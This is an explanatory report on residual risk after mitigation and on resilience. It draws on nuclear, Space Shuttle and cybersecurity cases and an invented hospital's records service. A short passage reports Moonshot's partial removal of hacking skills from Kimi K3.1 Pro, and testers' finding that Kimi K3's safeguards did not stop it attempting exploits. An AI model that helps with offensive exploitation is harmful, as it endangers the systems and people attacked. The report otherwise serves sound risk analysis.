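# Residual risk after mitigation, and resilience to unforeseen threats

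## What residual risk and resilience are

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls, the measures it takes to reduce the chance or harm of an unwanted event. Resilience is a system's ability to prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to harmful events. No set of controls removes every risk, so a system also needs a way to cope when one of the remaining risks turns into an event. Engineers, emergency planners and computer-security specialists therefore often use the two terms together.

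### Risk as a list of scenarios

A definition of risk that engineers commonly start from comes from two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer is a list of scenarios, and each line of the list holds a triplet: a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and a measure of the damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole set:

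$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), the nuclear power industry, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in particular, has used this definition.

The example in this section is an invented hospital with invented figures. Its critical function, the service whose loss would cause the harm that matters most, is emergency care. One function-day is one day of that service at full level, so running at half level for ten days loses five function-days. The hospital's analysts list three scenarios for the coming year.

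| Scenario | Chance and loss without controls | Control | Chance and loss with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power failure | 0.30, 1 function-day | Backup generator | 0.03, 1 function-day |
| Ransomware (software that locks the patient records until someone pays) | 0.10, 10 function-days | Offline copies of the records | 0.10, 4 function-days |
| Flood in the basement | 0.01, 30 function-days | None | 0.01, 30 function-days |

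Many people define risk as probability times consequence. On that view the power failure and the flood are equal before any controls, at 0.3 function-days a year each. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, because a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe are "clearly not the same thing at all". They kept the whole list of scenarios, ordered it by damage, and added up the probabilities starting from the worst. This gives a curve showing the chance of losing at least a given amount, provided the scenarios are mutually exclusive. Without controls, the hospital has a 0.41 chance of losing a function-day or more, a 0.11 chance of losing ten or more, and a 0.01 chance of losing thirty. Controls reduce the first figure to 0.14 and the second to 0.01. They also cut the expected loss from 1.6 function-days a year to 0.73, but the chance of a month-long closure stays at 0.01.

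Kaplan and Garrick also allowed for uncertainty in the figures in such a table. They used "frequency" for how often an event would occur if the same year at the hospital were repeated many times, and "probability" for the analyst's degree of confidence. The true frequency of the flood is unknown and might be 0.002 or 0.05, so an honest analyst spreads some confidence over the whole range. The single curve then becomes a family of curves.

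Other bodies define risk more loosely. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) lists the triplet in its glossary as one of several ways to describe risk, and distinguishes these descriptions from the risk itself. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be positive. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints ISO's vocabulary unchanged. The triplet is more useful for residual risk because readers can see which entry a control changes and where the list ends.

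### What controls leave behind

ISO defines a control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", and notes that controls do not always have the effect people intend or assume. Inherent risk, the second column of the hospital's table, is the risk before controls. ISO's vocabulary doesn't define the term, and some practitioners use it to mean the risk with no controls at all, while others mean the risk under whatever controls already exist. This report uses the first meaning, although a hospital with no controls at all is hard to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick counted even awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it. They also held that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as we like but never zero.

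ISO defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment". Treatment includes more than controls, since an organisation can also abandon the activity, share the risk through insurance or another contract, or keep the risk by informed decision. In its notes to the definition, ISO adds that "Residual risk can contain unidentified risk" and gives "retained risk" as another name for residual risk. These two notes are hard to reconcile, because ISO describes retention as accepting the gain or loss from a particular risk, and an organisation can't accept a particular risk that it hasn't identified.

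The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives three definitions of *residual risk*, all taken from government publications. Two define it as the portion of risk that remains after security measures or countermeasures. The third is the risk that remains after an organisation has documented and carried out its responses. None explicitly includes or excludes unidentified risk, and a reader of the third could easily take residual risk to mean only the documented risks that remain.

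The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) goes further in *Residual risk* (2017), defining the term as disaster risk that remains "in unmanaged form" even where effective measures are in place, and that requires standing emergency response and recovery capacity. The annotation to the definition adds social safety nets and risk transfer, such as insurance. This definition already implies something close to resilience, because if some risk always remains, somebody has to be ready to respond.

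### Known and unidentified risk

Residual risk consists of known unmitigated risk, which people have identified and left in place, and unidentified risk, which no assessment has listed. For example, seat belts make injury in a car crash less likely and less severe, but some belted passengers still get hurt, which is a known unmitigated risk. If the buckles on one car model open under a sideways load and no one has found the fault yet, everyone who drives that model carries an unidentified risk.

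Whether a risk counts as identified depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. He would have said that reaching in for his letters was perfectly safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. The classification also changes as people learn. If the carmaker discovers the buckle fault and puts off the recall, the fault goes from an unidentified risk to a known but unmitigated one, even though the buckle has not changed.

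Everything in the last column of the hospital's table is known unmitigated risk: the one time in ten that the generator fails to start, the four days it takes to restore the records, and all of the flood risk. The table has no row for unidentified risk. A fault that stops every infusion pump in the building at the same hour might be an example, but it becomes an identified risk once an analyst writes it down.

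Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks at US nuclear power plants, argued that they could not trust its result, however careful the work, because the possible scenarios are infinite and any list of them is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that no list could be complete, but they rejected the conclusion that the country should not build reactors, because a risk analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding one row, $s_{N+1}$, to cover all scenarios not otherwise listed. The question is then what probability to assign to that row. There is always at least one piece of evidence, namely that no scenario in the row has happened so far, since any that had would have its own row. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can take that into account.

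This adds information, but only about part of the triplet. A record with no unlisted events puts an upper bound on how often they can plausibly occur, though the bound is loose for a new system with a short record. The record gives no value for $x_{N+1}$, the damage such an event would do.

### Resilience and its four phases

The definition of resilience at the head of this section follows the US National Research Council's *Disaster Resilience* (2012), which names four abilities: to prepare and plan for adverse events, to absorb them, to recover from them and to adapt to them more successfully. The report joins the four with "and" in its running text but with "or" in its boxed definition, so it is not quite clear whether a resilient community needs them all. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (Linkov and Kott, 2018) applies the same phases to computer systems, drawing on earlier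 work that ties one feature to each phase.

Planning depends on identifying the critical function. The hospital has to decide that emergency care comes first before it can plan to protect it. Absorbing depends on a threshold, beyond which the system stops coping and shifts into a different state. The emergency department may manage with a third of its nurses absent but have to close when half are absent. Recovery concerns how long the service stays degraded. Adaptation draws on memory, which shows in whether the hospital changes how it works after the ransomware attack or only restores the old arrangement.

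None of these steps requires planners to know which event is coming. The National Research Council calls this an all-hazards approach and gives the example of Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where planning for a nuclear accident helped in a different kind of disaster. A hospital whose staff can run the emergency department on paper for a week is prepared for ransomware, and also for a burst pipe in the server room that its planners had not listed as a risk.

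Definitions of resilience vary. ISO defines it as an organisation's "adaptive capacity" in a complex and changing environment and does not mention recovery. The Society for Risk Analysis offers several definitions, the first of which is the ability to sustain or restore basic functionality after an event, "even unknown". *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023), by infrastructure researchers at the German Aerospace Center, cites a review that compares 251 definitions, along with critics who call resilience a buzzword. It defines resilience as the ability to deal with "unspecific and possibly unforeseen disruptive events", which includes foreseen events too.

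### Robustness and security

Linkov and Kott distinguish resilience from robustness by comparing two systems that initially perform equally well. To compare robustness, they suppose the same unexpected event hits both, and the more robust system is the one that performs better afterwards. If an unforeseen software fault leaves hospital A running at 80 per cent and hospital B at 40, A is more robust. To compare resilience, they assume equal damage, and the more resilient system is the one that has recovered further after a set period $T$. If both hospitals fall to 40 per cent, and a week later A is at 90 per cent and B at 60, A is more resilient for a $T$ of one week. But if B reaches 100 per cent on the tenth day while A is still at 90, B is more resilient for a $T$ of ten days. This dependence on $T$ is one reason measuring resilience is a subject of its own.

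The comparison does not match the four phases exactly. Absorbing a shock is one of the phases, but the robustness test compares how much performance a system loses at the moment of impact, and Linkov and Kott's test for resilience covers only recovery. They do say the two properties need to be understood together, because recovery time usually depends on the extent of the damage and a system that lacks robustness will often fail beyond recovery. The simplest way to keep the terms apart is to use robustness for withstanding an unexpected event without losing performance, and resilience for the whole course from preparation to adaptation.

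Security is a separate concept, which Linkov and Kott define, following the dictionary, as freedom from danger or threat. The Society for Risk Analysis has a more workable definition, under which a system is secure if it carries no unacceptable risk from the intentional acts of intelligent actors. Under that definition, a flood has no bearing on security. A hospital can also be secure but have little resilience if its defences against intruders are excellent and none of its staff have practised working without the computers.

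### Where the word came from

Alexander (2013), in *Resilience and disaster risk reduction*, shows that the word "resilience" is much older than 1973, when many writers believe the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling coined it. Ecology and psychology took the word from mechanics, where the engineer Rankine had used it to describe the strength and deformation of steel beams.

Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) gave the word "resilience" its concern with the unexpected. Holling argued that it makes sense to watch for departures from constant performance and correct them in an engineer's device, which performs set tasks within a narrow range of predictable conditions. But if a system keeps facing unexpected conditions, the question is whether it persists. His examples include the Great Lakes fisheries before 1930. Crews took large catches of sturgeon, herring and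 whitefish for a long time, then the populations dropped suddenly and did not return to their old numbers when fishing eased. Holling warned that managing a fish stock for the maximum steady yield might raise its chance of extinction.

The idea then moved back towards engineering. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, points to *Brittle Power*, in which Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and credited Holling. As Mentges and colleagues point out, Holling used "stability" for the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and contrasted it with resilience. Linkov and Kott's test, which ranks systems by how far they have recovered after a period $T$, is closer to what Holling called stability than to what he called resilience.

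### A proposal about what resilience is for

Linkov and Kott write that residual risk remains whenever people identify risks and act to reduce them. Assessing and managing resilience is then "in part" an effort to deal with the "remaining known, but unmitigated, risk", and it should also strengthen the system's ability to respond to unknown or emerging threats. In ISO's terms, both the known, unmitigated risk and the risk from unknown or emerging threats are residual risk. An emerging threat, such as a method of attack devised after the hospital drew up its list, starts out unidentified but may soon be identified.

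The statement is a proposal about how to divide the work, and Linkov and Kott support it with reasoning and conceptual cost diagrams. They leave decision models for finding the best balance between reducing risk and improving recovery to later research. Some specialists doubt that resilience management adds anything to good risk management. The claim about known risk is easier to check, because a hospital can simulate a flood and time its recovery. For unidentified threats, a fair test would have to compare similar systems that spent the same amount, one on resilience and the other on further controls, and count the function-days each lost to events that neither had listed.

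## Why controls leave risk behind, and how to estimate it

Controls leave risk behind for several reasons, and each distorts estimates of the remaining risk differently. If a control sometimes fails, an analyst can measure its failure rate and multiply it into the risk estimate. That calculation does not account for scenarios the analyst did not list, or for a single weakness that lets an attacker past every control at once.

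### Controls that work only in part

Moonshot is a Chinese AI company that lets anyone download and run its models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the release would not push the limits of what free models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material left in and 33.3 per cent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

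The control removed about a tenth of the model's score. But the rest of the training had added far more hacking ability than the cuts took away, so the new model carries more residual risk than the old one, which had no such cuts. Whether the control succeeded depends on its purpose. DeepSeek's rival free model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so Moonshot stayed below the limit it had set itself. But a hospital worried about attackers who use free models gains very little from the control. Moonshot also can't tighten it later, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

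Safeguards built into a model can also fail. In an evaluation published by NIST, US and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

When a control stops only some attacks, each further control tends to reduce risk by less. Suppose the invented hospital's records service faces 20 serious attacks a year, and each control stops nine in ten of the attacks that reach it. These figures replace the ransomware row in the earlier table. The first control stops 18 attacks a year, the second 1.8 and the third 0.18. If all three cost the same, the third costs a hundred times as much as the first for each attack it stops.

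Linkov and Kott draw a conceptual cost curve for cyber risk with this general shape. They explain that hardening a few critical components is affordable, but when nobody knows the nature of the threat, defenders have to protect every part against every kind of attack.

Software flaws give a rough idea of the scale. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363 were known to have been exploited. That is about 73 disclosed flaws for each one known to be exploited, though the true ratio is probably lower because some exploitation goes unnoticed. Defenders can't tell in advance which flaws will matter, so to reduce the last part of the risk they must make many repairs that turn out to be unnecessary.

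### Scenarios missing from the list

Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for unlisted scenarios corresponds to what nuclear engineers call completeness uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term for uncertainty about contributors to risk that a plant's model leaves out. Some of these omissions are unknown, but analysts know about others. For example, a plant may have no earthquake model, its analysts may lack the resources to model fires started by earthquakes, or engineers may disagree about how to represent ageing equipment.

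When a model is known to omit something, the NRC accepts either a larger model or a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item could not matter much. Neither is possible for something nobody has thought of, so the NRC relies instead on safety margins and on a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

A risk can therefore be identified and still be missing from the total. If analysts know about an earthquake risk but leave it out of the model, the residual-risk figure will be too low, just as it would be if they had never identified it.

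*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) tried to estimate the gap between predicted and actual risk. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per year of reactor operation. By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the predicted rate.

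Benjamin and colleagues attribute the excess accidents to omissions. The study left out the inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room that let the Three Mile Island accident progress, and risk analyses of the time did not cover the kind of operator action that set off Chernobyl. They count only Fukushima as a risk that analysts had listed, which leaves one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the original prediction.

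Three accidents are a small sample. If 1 in 20,000 had been right for every reactor, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75 and the chance of three or more about 4 per cent, so bad luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The study also concerned American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. However, three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting melted cores instead of accidents would give five. The factor of 4 to 10 is useful as a warning about how large the gap can be, but much less useful as a correction to apply elsewhere.

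The Space Shuttle gives a second measurement. After the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA analysts recalculated the full risk of earlier flights with a model that included what both accidents had revealed. Benjamin and colleagues then removed those lessons from the model to estimate the listed risk, meaning the risk a detailed analysis would have found at the time. The full risk was about five times the listed risk before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost in 1986, and about three times before the 87th.

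*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the Shuttle's risk and found that it hardly fell over the first 25 flights, despite the successes before 1986, because nobody had dealt with its causes. The risk fell in steps, mostly after an accident had shown engineers what was driving it.

### Interactions nobody planned

Analysts can list the failure of every part and still miss how those failures interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents caused by such interactions in *Normal Accidents* (1984), with Three Mile Island as his leading example. In March 1979 a pump feeding water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A control room light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve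 was shut. Cooling water kept escaping. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Each of these faults was unremarkable on its own. Perrow argued that accidents like this are to be expected in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that operators did not plan and cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to step in. Adding safety devices may not help such a system much, since every device is another part that can interact with the rest.

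Both Shuttle accidents fit the first half of the theory. On Challenger, gas escaping past a seal in a booster rocket struck the external fuel tank. On Columbia, foam from the tank punctured the wing. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, such interactions may have little to do with the links that engineers design, so testing one subsystem at a time tends to miss them.

Perrow's claim that the accidents are unavoidable is more doubtful. Other organisational researchers have pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have few serious accidents. Launch records also suggest that engineers can remove bad interactions once they have seen them. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the first Soviet rockets of the Molniya and Soyuz family, developed in a great hurry, had about ten times the failure risk that known causes would explain. For the American Atlas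 the ratio was about three. For Delta it was about one, because its designers started from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Across these programmes the chance of losing a vehicle halved about every 40 flights.

The evidence supports Perrow for new systems and his critics for old ones that people have watched fail many times. The Thor rocket failed in five of its first ten launches, and the owner of a nuclear plant or a hospital can't accept that many failures in order to learn.

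### Protection that adds risk

A control can also raise the risk, for example by encouraging people to put more in harm's way. The geographer Gilbert White drew attention to this pattern in flood defence in the 1940s, and it is now known as the levee effect. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build on the land behind it, and when a flood eventually comes over the top, there is far more for it to destroy.

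Suppose a levee cuts the annual chance of a flood from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and the number of houses on the plain then grows from 100 to 2,000. If a flood destroys every house, the expected loss rises from 10 houses a year to 20, even though the levee works as designed.

New Orleans is the usual example. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in 1965, Congress authorised a larger system of levees, and developers built on low-lying land to the east. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina broke through the defences and flooded most of the city. The planning scholar Raymond Burby argued in 2006 that the federal protection had encouraged the building. It is hard to say how much, because cities also grow for other reasons. The people who moved there also got decades of use from the land. Still, the case shows that an estimate of residual risk made when a levee opens will go out of date as people move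 in. The hospital could make the same mistake by giving up its paper forms because the records service now seems safe.

Controls also fail in ways that do harm directly. On 17 November 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost the use of an internal network that carries classified information. Organisations had been repairing security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, after an alert the month before. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the repairs had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

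The agency's own account was vaguer. It attributed the outage to scheduled routine maintenance and said that mission-critical capabilities stayed fully operational (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources who agree with Clayton. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

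Haste may have contributed to that month's outages generally. The Straits Times quotes Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security, who said that organisations install urgent fixes within hours, often before they finish testing them, and that these fixes change components that all the other software relies on. His explanation fits the volume of work. Microsoft alone addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, as AI tools made flaws quicker and cheaper to find. It is not public whether anyone rushed the NSA's patch. The outage shows that the hospital's analysts should give the patch its own line in the table, but not that patching was the wrong choice, since leaving the flaws open would also have carried a risk.

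Tuning a system to a list of threats can weaken it against threats that aren't on the list. Jean Carlson and John Doyle showed this with a model forest in 1999. A planner plants trees on a grid where sparks land more often in some places than in others. Each spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The planner gets the most timber by planting densely and putting the firebreaks where sparks are common. That forest loses very little in a normal year. But if the sparks start landing somewhere else, a single one can burn a huge area, and a forest planted at random would have had less to lose.

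This result comes from a model. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* that the same is true of engineered systems, which may be efficient when tuned for normal operation but brittle when something happens that nobody modelled. The Shuttle provides some practical evidence. Hamlin found that its risk could rise when the programme traded safety margin for performance. Outside events could also raise the risk. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a federal directive, debris strikes increased, and Benjamin and colleagues estimated that total risk rose by about 80 per cent.

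### An estimate for the hospital's records service

The invented hospital has three controls on its records service: a filter on incoming messages, a second check at login, and software that detects and removes intruders. Each lets 10 per cent of attacks through. An attack succeeds if it gets past all three.

If three controls each have a 0.1 chance of failing to stop an attack, and they fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. With 20 attacks a year, an average of 0.02 succeed each year, or one every fifty years.

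The hospital has no particular reason to make the strong assumption that its controls fail independently. Suppose a contractor maintains the records software over a remote connection. Messages on that connection don't pass through the filter, the contractor's account is exempt from the second login check, and the detection software treats it as trusted. An attacker who steals the contractor's password defeats all three controls. This is a shared-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several controls at once.

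Let $c$ be the share of attacks that take such a route, $N$ the number of attacks a year, and $q$ the share of ordinary attacks that each control lets through. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

$$\lambda = N\,[\,c + (1 - c)\,q^3\,]$$

With $c$ at 1 per cent, this gives 20 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.22 successful attacks a year, which is one every four or five years. That is eleven times the first answer. The next table shows the results for other values of $c$, and the benefit to the hospital of a fourth control that, like the other three, would let 10 per cent of ordinary attacks through but do nothing about the contractor's connection.

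| Share of attacks on the shared route | Successes a year, three controls | Successes a year, four controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The fourth control cuts the risk by nine-tenths in the first row but by less than a tenth in the third. The hospital would do much better to close half of the shared route, which would bring the risk down to about 0.12.

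Testers can detect the shared route only by sending the same attack against all three controls in turn. Testing the controls one at a time would not reveal it, because with $c$ at 1 per cent each control lets through 10.9 per cent of all attacks, which no realistic test could distinguish from 10 per cent. In 300 attempts against all three controls, testers should see about three successes if the shared route exists and probably none if it doesn't, provided that some of them think of trying the contractor's account.

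Choosing controls that differ from each other can make a shared route less likely. In *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a NATO workshop report, Kott, Blakely and colleagues (2018) argue that varied operating systems, programming languages and access channels force an attacker to prepare several strategies or get lucky, though they note that variety also makes more work for administrators. Variety would not have helped here, because the contractor's exemption would get past products from three different companies as easily as three from the same company.

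### What the sum leaves out

The figure of 0.22 covers only attacks that succeed. It does not measure how long the records service would be down, so it cannot by itself give function-days, which depend on the hospital's recovery figures. It also excludes every loss that does not start with an attacker, such as one caused by a failed patch or a burst pipe.

The calculation assumes the controls are always on. If all three run on one server that is down for maintenance one day a year, and there are 20 attacks a year, then on average about 20/365 = 0.055 attacks a year arrive while the controls are off. That alone is more than twice the 0.02 from the first calculation, even if no attacker waits for that day.

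The calculation also assumes that attackers' behaviour stays the same, but attackers, unlike floods, can learn where the defences are weak. Once one of them finds the contractor's connection and sells the information, $c$ will rise above 1 per cent.

Then there are the causes that nobody has listed. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose to give them a term of their own. They start from a belief about the total chance of failure from any cause, $P_T$, based on experience with similar systems. They compare it with the chance from known causes, $P_K$, which comes out of the risk analysis. If unknown causes operate independently of known ones, the chance of failure from unknown causes is

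$$P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K}$$

The ratio $P_K / P_T$ is the completeness of the analysis, the share of the total risk that the analysts found.

For the hospital, a rate of 0.22 successes a year means about a 0.20 chance of at least one in a given year. If 3 in 10 comparable hospitals lose their records service each year, for whatever reason, then $P_T$ is 0.30, $P_U$ is about 0.13, and the analysis is about two-thirds complete. If the analyst had assumed independent controls, $P_K$ would be 0.02 and the analysis would be about 7 per cent complete. An analyst can therefore tell from other hospitals' losses that the analysis is missing something large, but not what it is.

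The method depends on an accurate estimate of the total. Everett and Dezfuli argue that engineers usually have one, because most new systems resemble old ones. Launch vehicles have never done much better than 1 failure in 200, so anyone who estimates a new design's failure rate at below 1 in 500 should have to explain why. The hospital's comparison is weaker, since the other hospitals have different controls and may define an outage differently.

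The independence assumption is also debatable, and Everett and Dezfuli give arguments on both sides. Analysts have studied the known causes closely, so any remaining causes are probably unrelated to them. But a badly run organisation is likely to have more failures of every kind, so its known and unknown risks would rise and fall together. The second argument seems stronger for a hospital, where the same few people look after all the systems.

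The missing figure cannot be taken from rocket data. In the programmes that Benjamin and colleagues studied, total risk ranged from about one to about ten times the listed risk, depending mainly on how new the design was and how rushed its builders were.

### Stating how uncertain the figures are

The hospital's analysts need to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Even if 0.22 were exactly right, nobody could predict what would happen in a particular year. The NRC calls this aleatory uncertainty, and more knowledge doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the analysts not knowing whether 0.22 is right.

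The first kind makes it slow to learn from experience. Suppose the records service goes five years without a successful attack. The chance of that is about 90 per cent if the true rate is 0.02 successful attacks a year, and about 33 per cent if it is 0.22. An analyst who thought the two rates equally likely at the start should now favour the lower one by a little under three to one. Five quiet years are therefore some evidence that the controls work, but a hospital that treats them as proof is wrong about one time in four.

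Under the NRC's guidance, analysts handle the second kind by replacing a single value with a probability distribution, as Kaplan and Garrick did. If the 10 per cent for the message filter came from a test in which 5 of 50 attacks got through, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 3 to 22 per cent. If all three controls really let through 22 per cent of attacks, the hospital would have 0.21 successful attacks a year even with no shared route, about ten times the first estimate.

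The three distributions may also be linked. If the hospital took its 10 per cent for every control from the same set of tests, an error in those tests shifts all three figures in the same direction. The NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose the true share is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent, and is the same for all three controls. The average share is still 10 per cent, but the average of the cubes is 0.00175, compared with 0.001 for the cube of the average, so the expected number of successes is 0.035 a year instead of 0.02. The estimate rises by three-quarters even though the controls themselves have nothing in common, because the analysts' uncertainty about them is shared.

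The share of attacks on the shared route is harder to estimate because the hospital has no data on it. The NRC treats the handling of shared-cause failure as a modelling assumption, and advises checking how much the answer changes when such assumptions change. The table above does that for $c$. Direct tests can set an upper limit on the success rate of attacks against all three controls together. If testers send 50 such attacks and none succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent would succeed. That still allows more than one success a year. They would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to bring the limit down to 1 per cent, and the limit only applies to attacks like the ones they tried.

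### How false precision shows itself

A precise risk estimate can be badly wrong. According to the NASA paper *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, managers believed before 1986 that the chance of a Shuttle accident was 1 in 100,000. Someone could have checked that figure against the flight record. At that rate, NASA would expect one loss in about 270 years of daily launches, but the Shuttle had flown only 24 times. No analysis supported the figure either, because NASA had largely given up risk analysis after the estimates for the Apollo programme came out disturbingly high. After the accident, analysts estimated the chance at roughly 1 in 100.

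Proper analyses did better but were still too optimistic. The forecasts that Benjamin and colleagues collected include a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, an estimate of 1 in 35, and one of 1 in 131 from a limited study in 1985. In hindsight, Hamlin puts the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. Competent people's estimates of the same risk differed by a factor of several hundred, so the third digit of "1 in 131" is meaningless.

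The hindsight figure may also be somewhat too high. If the risk had been 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss would have been about one in eight, which is unlikely but quite possible.

A range around an estimate can mislead just as badly if it covers only part of the uncertainty. Everett and Dezfuli criticise the usual practice of giving decision-makers a distribution that reflects only the uncertainty in the inputs, because they think it creates the false impression that the analysis has dealt with uncertainty. The hospital could produce such a range by varying each control's 10 per cent within its interval and leaving $c$ at zero. The range would look careful, but readers would see no sign of the contractor's connection in it.

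The hospital's analysts would do better to report something like 0.2 successful attacks a year, with a range of about 0.02 to 1.2 on present evidence. Most of that range comes from not knowing how many attacks could bypass all three controls. The figure excludes outages without an attacker and any kind of attack that nobody has listed. It needs revising whenever the hospital moves more of its work onto the records service.

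## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The invented hospital's analysts can report about 0.2 successful attacks a year on the records service. Whether the hospital should live with that risk also depends on what it would cost to reduce it further and on who would be harmed if nobody did. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that, strictly speaking, people accept options that carry risks, rather than the risks themselves. A risk can therefore become unacceptable without growing, because a better option has become available.

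### The order of the decision

The analysts first state the remaining risk. With offline copies of the records, a successful attack causes a loss of four function-days, so at 0.22 attacks a year the expected loss is about 0.9 function-days a year. The range of 0.02 to 1.2 attacks a year gives an expected annual loss of 0.1 to 4.8 function-days.

They then name the people who bear the risk, mainly patients whom ambulances would have to take elsewhere, and the person who owns the decision. Security consultant Jeffrey Slotnick argues in SecurityInfoWatch's *Residual Risk and the Dangerous Comfort of Mitigation* that business executives own residual risk and the security team only advises them. His reasoning applies to the hospital because the owner needs the authority to pay for more controls or close the service, and the head of IT can do neither.

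The owner compares the estimate with a criterion. The hospital should choose that criterion before anyone sees the estimate, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the estimate will pass. The owner then records the reasons for the decision, including the rejected options and their cost, and sets the conditions for reviewing it. For the records service, these might be a date one year ahead, a change of contractor, a doubling in the number of attacks, or an outage at a similar hospital from a cause not on the list.

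This procedure works for known unmitigated risk, but nobody can compare an unlisted threat with an acceptance criterion. The owner can only choose to run the service knowing that the list of threats is incomplete, and pay for some ability to recover from those it misses.

### Four criteria applied to one case

Suppose the hypothetical hospital could halve the attacks that bypass its controls through the contractor, at a cost of £60,000 a year. Successful attacks would fall from 0.22 to 0.12 a year, saving about 0.4 function-days a year. If the board values a function-day at £100,000, the saving is worth about £40,000, which is £20,000 less than the measure costs. Whether the board should still fund it depends on the criterion it uses to accept risk.

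| Criterion | The board's rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | No more than 0.25 successful attacks a year | Accept the risk at 0.22 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Pay unless the cost is more than three times the saving | Pay the £60,000 |
| Weighing against benefit | Pay only if the saving is worth more than the cost | Accept the risk |
| Comparison with alternatives | Do no worse than similar hospitals | Accept the risk |

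Fixed limits are the easiest to explain. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggested that the risk of death should not ordinarily exceed 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. These limits protect each individual, however much other people gain from the activity. But a limit of 0.25 gives the hospital no reason to fix a flaw once its risk is down to 0.22, even if the flaw would cost little to fix. And if the estimate could be as high as 1.2, the hospital can't tell whether it meets the limit. A limit on the chance of an attack also differs from an impact tolerance, which is the longest or largest loss of a critical function that people judge bearable.

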